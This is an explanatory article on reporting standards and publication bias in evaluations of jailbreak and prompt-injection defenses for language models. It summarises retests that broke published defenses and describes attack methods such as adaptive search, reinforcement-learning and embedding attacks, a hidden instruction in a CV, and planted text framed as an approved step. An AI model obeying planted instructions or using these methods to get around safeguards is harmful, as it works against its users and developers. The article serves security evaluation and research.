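# Reporting standards and publication bias in claims that a jailbreak defense works

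## What it means to claim that a jailbreak defense works

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to refuse. A jailbreak defense is any prompt, training method, filter or detector meant to make jailbreaks fail. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) count 116 distinct attacks and 63 distinct defenses in their survey of the field. People who propose a defense often report that almost no attack gets through it, but when other researchers have tried stronger attacks, most of the defenses they tested have failed. Both results can be honest, but seeing how requires knowing what the first claim means.

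### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the defenses against them

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), define a jailbreak as a series of steps. An attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse and rewrites it. The model answers the rewritten version, and a person or program decides whether the answer fulfills the original request. The rewriting may use role-play, a cipher, a long conversation that drifts toward the goal, or an automated search for strings that weaken the refusal. The answer is judged against the original request because the rewritten one may look nothing like it.

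A prompt injection is an instruction planted in data that a model reads, which makes the model act against its user's intent. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate, without touching the recruiter's system, hides a line of text in a CV telling the model to approve it. This can work because the model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives both as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this vulnerability.

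A jailbreaker is a user who works against the developer, while an injector is usually an outsider who works against the user. The two categories can overlap. Mia and colleagues, for example, count an injection as a jailbreak only if it also gets the model past an explicit safety policy. The two belong together when we judge evidence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested defenses against both kinds of attack and found the same faults in how their designers had tested them.

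The easiest defense to add is an instruction in the prompt. The developer restates the model's rules, marks off the untrusted part of the input, or repeats the user's task after that part. This needs no retraining, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the instruction.

To train a model against attacks, the developer collects or generates them and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, until the model refuses these attacks. The developer hopes the model will also refuse attacks that nobody has collected yet.

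Filters and detectors are programs separate from the model that read its input or output and substitute a stock refusal when they flag something. They are often small classifiers trained on both harmless prompts and known attacks. A developer can add one to almost any model without altering it.

Checks on internal states run while the model is computing its answer. A monitor reads the activations, the intermediate numbers inside the model, and blocks or steers the answer when they resemble the pattern that attacks produce. This requires access to the model's internals, and Mia and colleagues note that a monitor built for one model may work poorly on another.

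### How researchers test a defense

Researchers usually test a defense by applying an attack to each of a set of harmful requests and sending the results to the defended model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of those requests for which a judge rules that the attack succeeded. The judge may be a person, another model, or a rule as crude as searching the reply for stock phrases of refusal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, stress that a judge's ruling is a proxy, often a poor one, for whether the reply is the kind of behavior researchers want to prevent.

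A static attack is a fixed set of inputs collected before the defense is tested. These inputs worked against some earlier model, and the designers of a new defense may well have trained it on them or on similar inputs. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the particular defense being tested.

Attackers also differ in their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can calculate how a small change in the input would shift the output. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, which are sometimes just text and sometimes also include the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next token.

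The claim also depends on the attack budget, which is the queries, computing power, time or people an attacker may use. Budgets vary widely. Nasr and colleagues mention that GCG, a widely used automated attack, takes 500 rounds of 512 queries to tune a string of 20 tokens. That is 256,000 queries, far more than a person could type into a chat window.

The main side effect of a defense is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Mia and colleagues ran 16 defenses on two models. Two of the defenses were the best by ASR alone, bringing it to zero on the harmful prompts in a standard set, but they also refused all 250 harmless prompts in that set.

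### What a headline number leaves open

Take an invented example. A team builds a filter and reports that it cuts attack success from 60% to 2% on 100 harmful requests. Without the filter, 60 of the requests drew a harmful answer; with it, two did. (Even the one-number summary depends on who writes it. Xu and colleagues would record a "defense success rate" of 97%, the drop as a share of the original 60%. Mia and colleagues use the same name for the share of requests on which the attack failed, here 98%.)

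A reader who has only that sentence still lacks the answers to some basic questions.

- Which attacks did the team use? Mia and colleagues tested a defense that puts sample refusals in the prompt. It held three attacks to 0%, and another succeeded on 66% of requests. The 60% needs the same scrutiny: undefended models in their tests answered fewer than 4% of plainly worded harmful requests, so a team that tested with those would leave its filter almost nothing to stop.
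- How many tries did the attacker get? If every request has a 2% chance of success on each independent try, an attacker with 50 tries will get through on about 64 of the 100. If two of the requests always succeed and the other 98 never do, 50 tries change nothing. The reported 2% fits both cases.
- Who judged the replies? A judge that looks only for an opening refusal will miss a reply that refuses in its first line and complies in its second.
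- Which attacks did the team try and then leave out of the paper?
- What happened to harmless requests?

"Two of 100" describes what happened in one test, while "the filter works" is a claim about requests and attacks that the team never ran. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but calling the new treatment better is a claim about future patients, side effects and perhaps cost. The comparison is good up to a point, but attackers study a filter to find out how to make it fail, which patients do not do with a drug.

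### Why one attack can refute the claim

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack can get past the defense. They were writing about image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with tiny changes to a picture, but the same logic applies to jailbreak defenses. One of their measures takes the worst outcome that any permitted change can cause for each input, then averages these outcomes across inputs. For the filter, that means counting how many of the 100 requests have at least one permitted attack that succeeds.

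No test can try every permitted attack, so it finds only some of the attacks that succeed. Leaving aside chance and errors by the judge, further attacks can therefore raise the team's 2% but not lower it. Running many random trials doesn't help much. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker who looks for the failure on purpose may find it quickly.

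Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, states that people can see that a system is insecure when it fails, but no observation shows that it is secure, because the successful attack may not have happened yet. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the most an evaluation can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Failed attacks are still evidence, but how strong that evidence is depends on who was attacking and how hard they tried. The failure of ten attacks built for other defenses is very weak evidence, while a month of failure by skilled people who have read the filter's code is strong evidence, though not proof.

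Herley distinguishes between claims that a security measure is sufficient and claims that it is necessary. A single bad outcome can refute the claim that a measure is enough to prevent it, but no evidence can refute the claim that nobody is safe without the measure. Refuting that would take a system that lacks the measure and is known to be safe, and nobody can ever know that a system is safe. A vendor who retreats from "our filter stops these attacks" to "you are not safe without our filter" has therefore replaced a claim that can be tested with one that can't.

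No defense works against every attacker, since someone who can edit the model's parameters can undo any defense. A claim that a defense works therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a defense claim is usually either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Either the defender can dismiss every successful attack as outside the claim, or any attack counts, however unrealistic. Carlini and colleagues add that if a defender claims robustness only to changes of a certain kind and size, an attack that uses another kind of change is worth publishing but does not refute the claim.

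They rule out the assumption that the attacker does not know how the defense works. This follows Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have used since the nineteenth century. A defender may keep a small secret, such as a key, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives a good example of a complete claim, again for images: 90% accuracy when no pixel changes by more than 0.031 (on a scale from 0 to 1) and the attacker has full white-box access. A similar claim for the invented filter might be that an attacker who knows how the filter works, sees only the model's replies and sends at most 1,000 queries per request will get harmful answers to no more than five of these 100 requests. A single harmful answer would refute a claim that nothing gets through,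 but it doesn't refute this one, which allows for five. An attack method that stays within the limits and gets 40 harmful answers would refute it.

Experts disagree somewhat about how large a budget the threat model should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues allow a large one because they want to know whether a defense holds, not how much effort it takes to break. They don't consider a defense secure in any strong sense if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. David C, writing for people who have to run these systems, says the best they can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or impact of an attack, and warns them to beware of products whose makers claim to "stop" prompt injection. The two positions overlap, since Nasr and colleagues grant that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. A modest claim is sound if it states the attacker's budget,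 but a team misleads readers when it tests against casual attackers and writes as if it had tested against determined ones.

### Terms from clinical research

The evidence for a defense consists of attacks that failed, so it is unusually sensitive to omission. Leaving out the one attack that worked can make a refuted claim look supported, whereas leaving one bad trial out of ten shifts a drug's average result. Medical researchers have studied such omissions for decades, and most of the vocabulary for describing them comes from that research.

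Publication bias is the distortion that arises because favorable results are more likely to be published than unfavorable ones. The handbook of Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, defines it as publication or non-publication that depends on "the nature and direction of the results". *Reporting bias in medical research* (McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues, 2010) describes a 1980 trial of lorcainide, a drug against irregular heartbeat, in which nine of the 49 patients who took the drug died, compared with one patient in the placebo group. The investigators attributed the difference to chance. Development of the drug stopped for commercial reasons, and the results were not published until 1993. Throughout the 1980s doctors widely prescribed other drugs of the same class, which later studies linked to increased mortality. The investigators eventually wrote that earlier publication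 "might have provided an early warning of trouble ahead". On this account nobody falsified anything, but an unfavorable result about an abandoned drug went unpublished for years. Something similar would happen with the invented filter if several teams built similar filters, saw them fail and moved on to other work, while the team with the 2% wrote a paper.

Selective outcome reporting happens within a single study, when researchers choose which tests or measures to report based on the results. The filter team might run eight attacks and report only the five that the filter stopped, or measure over-refusal and leave it out because the result was bad.

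A weak baseline is a comparison too easy to show what a method is worth. For a defense, it is an attack too weak to test it. The team may describe every attack it ran, but the 2% will still mean little if they were all old attacks that nobody had adjusted to the filter. A reader who sees only the inflated number cannot tell a weak baseline from selective reporting, yet the two need different remedies. Full disclosure corrects selective reporting and lets readers see that an attack was weak, but it does not make the attack any stronger.

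Researchers preregister a study by filing a time-stamped public plan before they know the results. The filter team would name its attacks, budget and judge in the plan, and anyone could later compare the plan with the paper. In a registered report, reviewers also assess the question and the plan before any results exist. The journal or conference accepts the paper on that basis and publishes it whatever the results show, even if the filter failed. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper must disclose so that readers can judge it. For the filter, it would have to cover at least the attacks, the number of tries, the judge, the tests that went unreported and the harmless requests.

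## What happened when published defenses were attacked again

A retest is a later evaluation of a published defense, usually by different people using different attacks. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defenses for language models in a paper released in October 2025 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They bypassed all 12, and the attack success rate (ASR) reached 90% or more for ten of them. Other teams have found similar results with smaller sets of defenses, as had researchers who study image classifiers several times before. A few defenses have held up, at least in part.

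### How Nasr and colleagues ran their retest

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose recent and well-known defenses covering a wide range of techniques. Three of the 12 change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with delimiters, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds text that its designers optimized automatically against known attacks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters.

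The remaining two, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON protects agents, which are models that use tools such as email. It runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent still tries the same actions, an instruction hidden in the data probably caused them.

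The team tested only RPO and Circuit Breakers against jailbreaks, using HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. It tested the other ten defenses against prompt injections. For eight of those, it used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, calendars and files while an attacker plants text for the agent to read.

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes an input, scores how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to propose better ones. What varies is who or what does the proposing:

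- A gradient attack uses the model's internals to calculate which tokens to swap. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable on language models and used one only against RPO.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model without safety training writes the inputs and adjusts its own parameters according to how well they score. It gets the methods section of the defense's paper to read. For each test case it has 32 sessions of five attempts.
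- In the search attack, one language model writes variations on earlier attempts, another grades them from 1 to 10, and the best survive into the next round, for up to 800 queries.
- The human attackers were contestants in an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, but the search attack rarely needed it. Among successful searches, the median number of queries against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was 13 with no defense and between 14 and 46 with one, depending on the defense. The assumption about the attacker's access was more generous, since the search attack could see each filter's confidence score, which a real filter might not reveal.

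The competition had 40 challenges. In each one, contestants wrote text to plant in the agent's path, watched what the agent did and tried again, without knowing whether a defense was running. They beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that the search attack also tried, at least one contestant succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. That comparison is between many contestants and a single run of the search. Of the three people who each attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

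In the competition, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode succeeded without MELON, and 0.4% succeeded with it. MELON apparently made each attempt far less likely to work, but persistent contestants still got through. These rates are hard to interpret because contestants chose what to submit and how often. With PromptGuard, success rates mostly rose. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without the filter and 23.8% succeeded with it. Differences in who attempted the two challenges, or in how practiced they were, are a more likely explanation than the filter helping attackers.

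### Earlier figures and retest figures

Nasr and colleagues write that most of the 12 defenses originally reported attack success rates near zero. But for seven of the 12, the low rate they compare with their own result comes from a static test they ran themselves, using a single attack template included in AgentDojo.

For the other five defenses, the low figure came from the designers. MetaSecAlign's paper gives 2%. Data Sentinel's designers reported that it missed almost no attacks. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) reported 0% for attacks that imitate the delimiters its method relies on. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists RPO and Circuit Breakers among the defenses that had brought the attack success rate to nearly 0% on standard benchmarks.

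The AgentDojo figures in the table are for Gemini 2.5 Pro unless the row names another model. MetaSecAlign is itself a model.

| Defense | Earlier figure | Who produced it | Retest figure and attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | 28% | Retesters, static test | 99%, search |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | Retesters, static test | 95%, search |
| RPO | Nearly 0% | Designers, according to Li and colleagues | 98%, reinforcement learning; 96%, gradient |
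| Circuit Breakers | Nearly 0% | Designers, according to Li and colleagues | 100%, reinforcement learning |
| StruQ | 0% for imitated delimiters | Designers | 100%, reinforcement learning |
| MetaSecAlign | 2% | Designers, static test | 96%, search |
| Protect AI | 15% | Retesters, static test | 90%, search |
| PromptGuard | 26% | Retesters, static test | 94%, search |
| PIGuard | 0% | Retesters, static test | 71%, search |
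| Model Armor | 28% | Retesters, static test | 90%, search |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Designers | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, reinforcement learning |
| MELON | 0%; 23% on Llama 3.3 70B | Retesters, static test | 89%, search; on Llama, 76%, then 95% once the attacker knew the design |

The static attack success rates for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are not close to zero. In their text, Nasr and colleagues give a low of 1%, but that is for Spotlighting on one of the four models they tried, MetaSecAlign, whose makers had already trained it against injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static template succeeded 28% of the time with Spotlighting and 30% of the time with no defense, so even the static test gave little evidence that Spotlighting helped that model.

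A defense that does nothing can also get a perfect score if the model it is tested on already resists the attack. On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the static template never succeeded, with or without a defense, while the search attack succeeded against the undefended model 75% of the time.

The retest figures are more reliable than the earlier ones because the team checked the successful attacks by hand. Automated attacks sometimes fool the scoring program instead of the defense. But the figures can't be used to rank the defenses, since the benchmarks and attacks differ from row to row.

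### Circuit Breakers and StruQ under several attackers

Several teams have attacked Circuit Breakers, so its record shows how much the measured attack success rate depends on the attacker. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) included at least one hard attack in their tests. This was an embedding attack, which requires white-box access because it directly adjusts the numbers that represent the input tokens inside the model instead of changing the text. It succeeded 15.7% of the time on the protected Mistral model and 9.6% of the time on the protected Llama 3 model.

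A month later, Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, ran a modified version of the same attack using the original authors' code. Changing the method for updating the numbers and starting from a meaningful sentence instead of a row of x's raised the rates to 57.2% and 51.7%. Both rates rose to 100% when they then also sampled 20 responses during each attack, instead of one, and counted the attack as successful if any response was harmful.

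Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that this attacker is unrealistically strong for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. It matters mainly for models whose parameters anyone can download. Their attack also succeeded every time on three ordinary models without the defense. So they refuted the claim that Circuit Breakers resists attacks on the embeddings, but left open how well it resists attacks typed into a chat window.

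Li and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers, people who attack systems to find their weaknesses, to try to break four defended models through ordinary conversation. For each of 240 HarmBench requests, up to three people worked independently for at most 30 minutes each. An attempt counted as successful only if both a human reviewer and GPT-4o judged it so. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message, on three of the defenses and counted a request as broken if any of the six worked.

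| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| Cygnet | 0% (designers' own tests) | 70.4% |

LAT and DERTA are training methods, and Cygnet is a closed model that uses circuit breaking. More than 90% of the successful attacks took more than one turn. Successful attacks took an average of 12.6 to 17.3 minutes, depending on the defense.

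DERTA differs from the other defenses in the table because automated attacks exposed its weakness before any person tried to break it. Li and colleagues include it among the defenses that had reported almost no successful attacks, but six existing automated attacks, run with default settings, broke it on two-thirds of the requests.

The researchers discuss the limits of the human figures at length. People had several turns and could adjust the model's randomness, while the automated attacks had one turn and, in two cases, access to the model's internals, so the comparison is as much between two threat models as between people and programs. It also omits the undefended model, so it does not show how much protection each defense added. If anything, the human rates are probably too low, because real attackers can take longer than half an hour and need only the one answer they want.

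StruQ has a similar history. Its designers tried nine variations on its delimiters and could not break it. *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of close to 0% for hand-written injections and about 60% for GCG, the automated attack described earlier. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) criticizes tests of StruQ and similar methods for relying mainly on one injected instruction, which told the model to print a fixed phrase. Jia, Shao and colleagues used a wide range of tasks and adapted GCG to the defense. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their results as a success score of 0.80 to 1.00 against StruQ, on a scale from 0 to 1. For SecAlign, a related method, it gives 0.46 on one benchmark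 and 0.88 on another. Nasr and colleagues then returned to the original fixed-phrase test, and their attack succeeded in every case.

### What an attacker learns over several rounds

Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, tested three large commercial models instead of published defenses, but their design isolates the attacker's ability to build on earlier attempts, which a static test leaves out. They wrote 21 scenarios in which a model has a task and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password. An attacking model gets up to 15 rounds and has access to all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts each round with no record of the previous ones.

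In the first round, the attack success rate was 0% for Claude Opus 4.6, 0% for GPT-5.4 and 1.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the rates were 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8%, and they were still rising when the test ended. Jain and colleagues gave slightly higher figures, up to 19.0%, in an earlier conference abstract.

An attacker will usually do better with 15 tries than with one, even if it learns nothing between them, so the researchers ran a control on three of the scenarios. An attacker that remembered its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while one with the same 15 tries but no memory won none. In those scenarios, at least, the attacker gained from adapting, not just from repeating. When the defending model could also remember the earlier rounds, the success rate of the attacker with memory fell from 57.4% to 31.5%.

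Each pair of attacker and defender met only five times per scenario, and the attacking models sometimes refused to attack, so the figures are weak evidence of which of the three models is safest. They also don't measure how far any published claim was inflated, because no one had claimed 0% for these models on these scenarios.

### The same pattern in image classifiers

Published defenses for image classifiers had failed in the same way earlier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) attacked ten detectors of altered images, drawn from the first seven papers to propose such detectors, and evaded all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

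One of the ten detectors shows how much results can differ between static and adaptive attacks. On images of handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of altered images when the attacker did not know it was there. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the same attack at both the detector and the classifier, they succeeded 100% of the time, and the changes to the images had to be only about 10% larger.

The following year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. It covered all nine that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of these worked by spoiling the gradient, the calculation an attacker uses to decide how to change the picture. This stops the standard attack but does not remove the pictures that fool the classifier. The researchers worked around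 the spoiled gradients and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and one partially, staying within each paper's own threat model.

By 2020 nearly all new defense papers included some adaptive attack, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defenses from top conferences to see whether such defenses now held up. They got past all 13, with attacks simpler than the ones in the original papers. They contacted the designers of every defense, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one team, which did not reply.

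Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built a fixed package of four attacks, with no tuning for individual defenses, and ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured robust accuracy, the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. With a version of the package that used slightly more computation, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one of the models. The drop was more than 10% for 13 models. Nearly every paper had therefore overstated its result, but the overstatement that this test could find was modest for about three-quarters of the models.

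### Defenses that held up

Among the image defenses, adversarial training as Madry and colleagues practiced it held up most clearly. They generated new attacks against the model at every step of training and taught it to classify the altered images correctly. The strongest attacks in *Obfuscated Gradients* reduced the defense's accuracy to 47% when no pixel could change by more than 0.031, but did not invalidate its designers' claims. Croce and Hein still counted adversarial training among the few approaches that nobody had defeated.

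Adversarial training gave the image model only limited protection. The model gets fewer than half of the attacked images right, and the protection carries over poorly to other kinds of change. Nasr and colleagues argue that training language models against a fixed set of old attacks does not generalize, and that the kind of training that has worked on images generates new attacks throughout. Even that protects only against attacks of the type used in training.

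For language models, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a defense that held up. Progent is out-of-band, meaning it sits outside the model. It checks every action an agent tries to take against a set of rules and blocks whatever the rules do not allow, without trying to recognize malicious text. Its designers had reported that it cut the success rate of injections on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, and that their own adaptive attacks succeeded roughly 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

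In the retest, the standard AgentDojo attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an adaptive attack aimed at what looked like the weak point, a language model that updates Progent's rules as the agent works. This attack, which presented the malicious action in the planted text as a routine step already approved, succeeded 2.6% of the time.

The adaptive attack succeeded less often than the off-the-shelf one, which calls for caution because it probably means the adaptive attack was weak. The researchers suspect that its polite disguise made the agent less inclined to obey. They used one handwritten template and no automated optimization. The agent ran on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the test covered eight user tasks in each of three simulated workplaces. In one of the three, no attack succeeded even without a defense. With Progent, the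 share of tasks that the agent completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company whose products use this kind of defense, and they call the result a preliminary data point. The evidence for Progent is about as strong as the evidence for many of the broken defenses before anyone retested them, although there is a reason to expect more from Progent, because an attacker has to get the action past its rules as well as fool the model.

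Nasr and colleagues did not test a related group of defenses that includes CaMeL. With these defenses, the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, so planted text cannot change which actions it takes. The team saw no point in running the attack because it was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. For those scenarios, certain failure is a stronger result than any low attack success rate. But the approach suits only some tasks; for example, an agent that has to read an email to decide what to do next cannot plan everything in advance. CaMeL's designers have also demonstrated ways to leak information through it.

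Other defenses partly held up. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%, and PIGuard lowered it to 49%. Nasr and colleagues expect more attempts to raise those rates. PIGuard also did better than the other filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks with the filter, compared with 74% without it.

Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt telling the model to trust its main task over later text that contradicts it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 out of 270 to 70, but the effect varied between scenarios in ways an overall average would not show. In two scenarios that relied on faked authority, successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In the password scenario, 18 out of 45 attacks succeeded both before and after the paragraph was added.

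### Why retests do not give a rate of inflation

The retested defenses were not chosen at random, so these results can't show that nine in ten defenses fail. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defenses that use different techniques. Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that a top conference had accepted, and took only one when two seemed likely to fail in the same way. These are sensible ways to choose if the aim is to teach people how to attack, but they leave out obscure defenses, which may be worse than the famous ones. If the invented filter with its 2% appeared in a minor workshop, probably nobody would retest it.

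Retesters may also prefer defenses that look breakable and leave out those that don't. The team openly and reasonably omitted CaMeL and its relatives, but this means the "12 out of 12" result excludes some of the defenses most likely to survive. Access to code matters too, because a defense is much easier to attack when its designers have released the code, as Schwinn and Geisler acknowledged when they thanked the Circuit Breakers designers for releasing theirs.

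The sample of retested jailbreak defenses is very small next to the 63 defenses in Mia and colleagues' survey. Nasr and colleagues tested two jailbreak defenses, and Li and colleagues add LAT, DERTA and Cygnet, which is related to Circuit Breakers. The retests are also not independent. Three teams attacked Circuit Breakers, at least three attacked StruQ, and Carlini co-wrote four of the retests described here.

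Another difficulty is that the retesters fit the attack to the defense. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. This is the right way to refute a claim of robustness but a poor way to measure how much papers in general exaggerate, because the gap between published and retested results depends on the retester's skill and patience. In the two image studies from 2020, experts who studied each defense by hand got past all 13, while a fixed package of attacks lowered accuracy by more than 10% for only about a quarter of the models it was tried on. The defenses were different, so the comparison is rough, but some of the difference surely comes from the method.

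The studies that come closest to a fair sample set a selection rule and examined every paper that met it. *Obfuscated Gradients* covered every eligible paper at one conference and at least partially defeated seven of nine defenses. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers on their subject. Both samples are small, concern image classifiers, and predate the chatbots that people now try to jailbreak.

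Finally, a retest that fails to break a defense may go unreported. A researcher who spends a month on a defense without breaking it has little to publish, and cannot be sure whether the defense is strong or the attack was poor. Tramèr and colleagues state in a footnote that they reported every defense they initially selected, regardless of the result. No one knows how many other attempts have gone unreported. Narisetty and colleagues published a failed attempt to break a defense, but their company builds on that type of defense and so had a reason to welcome the result.

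## How much of the gap is publication bias

Retests have shown that published attack success rates (ASRs) are often far too low, but they can't show why. The defense's designers may have been the only team out of many to get a result worth publishing. They may have run an attack that worked and left it out of the paper. Or they may never have run an attack strong enough to work.

Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to the gap for jailbreak defenses. Indirect evidence suggests that most of the large gaps arise because the original evaluations left out strong attacks. Publication bias in the strict sense, where failed defenses go unpublished, probably explains only a small part of the gap for any one defense.

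### Three explanations for the same 2%

If the invented filter's 2% were the one good result among ten teams' attempts, no one could show it. That would take a list of every defense anyone had tested, compiled before the results came in, and no such list exists.

The available evidence is testimony from people who know the field. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) write in *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* that researchers may quickly abandon a new method that fails to beat existing ones, because they are unlikely to get it published. Negative results about someone else's method are better regarded and published more often. If this holds for jailbreak defenses, a failure found by a defense's designers is less likely to be published than one found by other researchers who retest it.

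Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted the papers cited in 16 surveys of AI security and privacy. Of those published in security conferences and journals, 189 were on attacks and 90 on defenses. That fits a preference for publishing attack papers, but researchers may also simply write more of them.

Other fields have firmer numbers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) cites a study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, in which researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. Machine learning has one partial record, because the ICLR conference releases rejected submissions along with their reviews. Someone could count the jailbreak defenses among them, but the count would miss work that nobody wrote up and work by authors who avoid the conference because it releases rejections. In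 a survey reported in *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoid conferences with this policy.

Suppose instead that the filter team ran eight attacks and reported only the five that failed. The team's logs, or a plan filed before the test, would reveal the omission. A confidential survey could give a rough idea of how common such omissions are. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) describes a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting, and suggests that machine-learning researchers could easily run their own. Nobody appears to have surveyed the people who build jailbreak defenses, so we can only suspect that some of them omit attacks.

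Attacks that a team never ran are the easiest to document, because a paper normally lists the ones it did run. Nasr and colleagues cite several defense papers that reuse fixed sets of old attack prompts, and others that run a general-purpose automated attack on a small budget without adapting it to the defense. They consider this worse than how image classifiers were tested a decade ago. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), about Google's own model, also notes that many academic evaluations rely on attacks that don't adapt. Neither work gives a percentage. A list of weak attacks also doesn't quite prove that a team ran nothing stronger, since it could have run a strong attack and not reported it.

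These three explanations don't cover everything. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a guardrail whose measured benefit depended on which text filled an internal slot that the guardrail read during the test. With the same attack, prompts, defense and judge, the benefit was statistically significant in three of four conditions or in none, depending on that text, and a stronger attack would not have exposed the problem.

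### How medical researchers counted the missing trials

Drug companies that want approval in the United States must report the results of all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whether or not they publish them. Researchers therefore have a complete list to compare with the journals. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) made that comparison for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

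| FDA's view of the trial | Published, in line with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | – | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 3 | 11 | 22 | 36 |

The journals contained 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared positive. According to the FDA, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The drugs' average effect looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data, and the difference ranged from 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

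Because they had the full list, the researchers could count unpublished trials separately from trials with misleading write-ups. They still couldn't tell whether the authors hadn't submitted the missing trials or the journals had rejected them. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, see the same difficulty in machine learning, where authors are reluctant to report negative results and publishers to accept them.

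A later analysis of the same 74 trials, *Hiding negative trials by pooling them*, found that a published article can still hide a trial's result. It counted only nine trials as completely unpublished. Another 23 had appeared only in articles that pooled several trials, and readers could find the individual result on the original question for just 22% of those trials. A defense paper that gives only an average ASR over ten attacks can hide a result in the same way, since the average is 8% when one attack succeeds 80% of the time and the other nine always fail.

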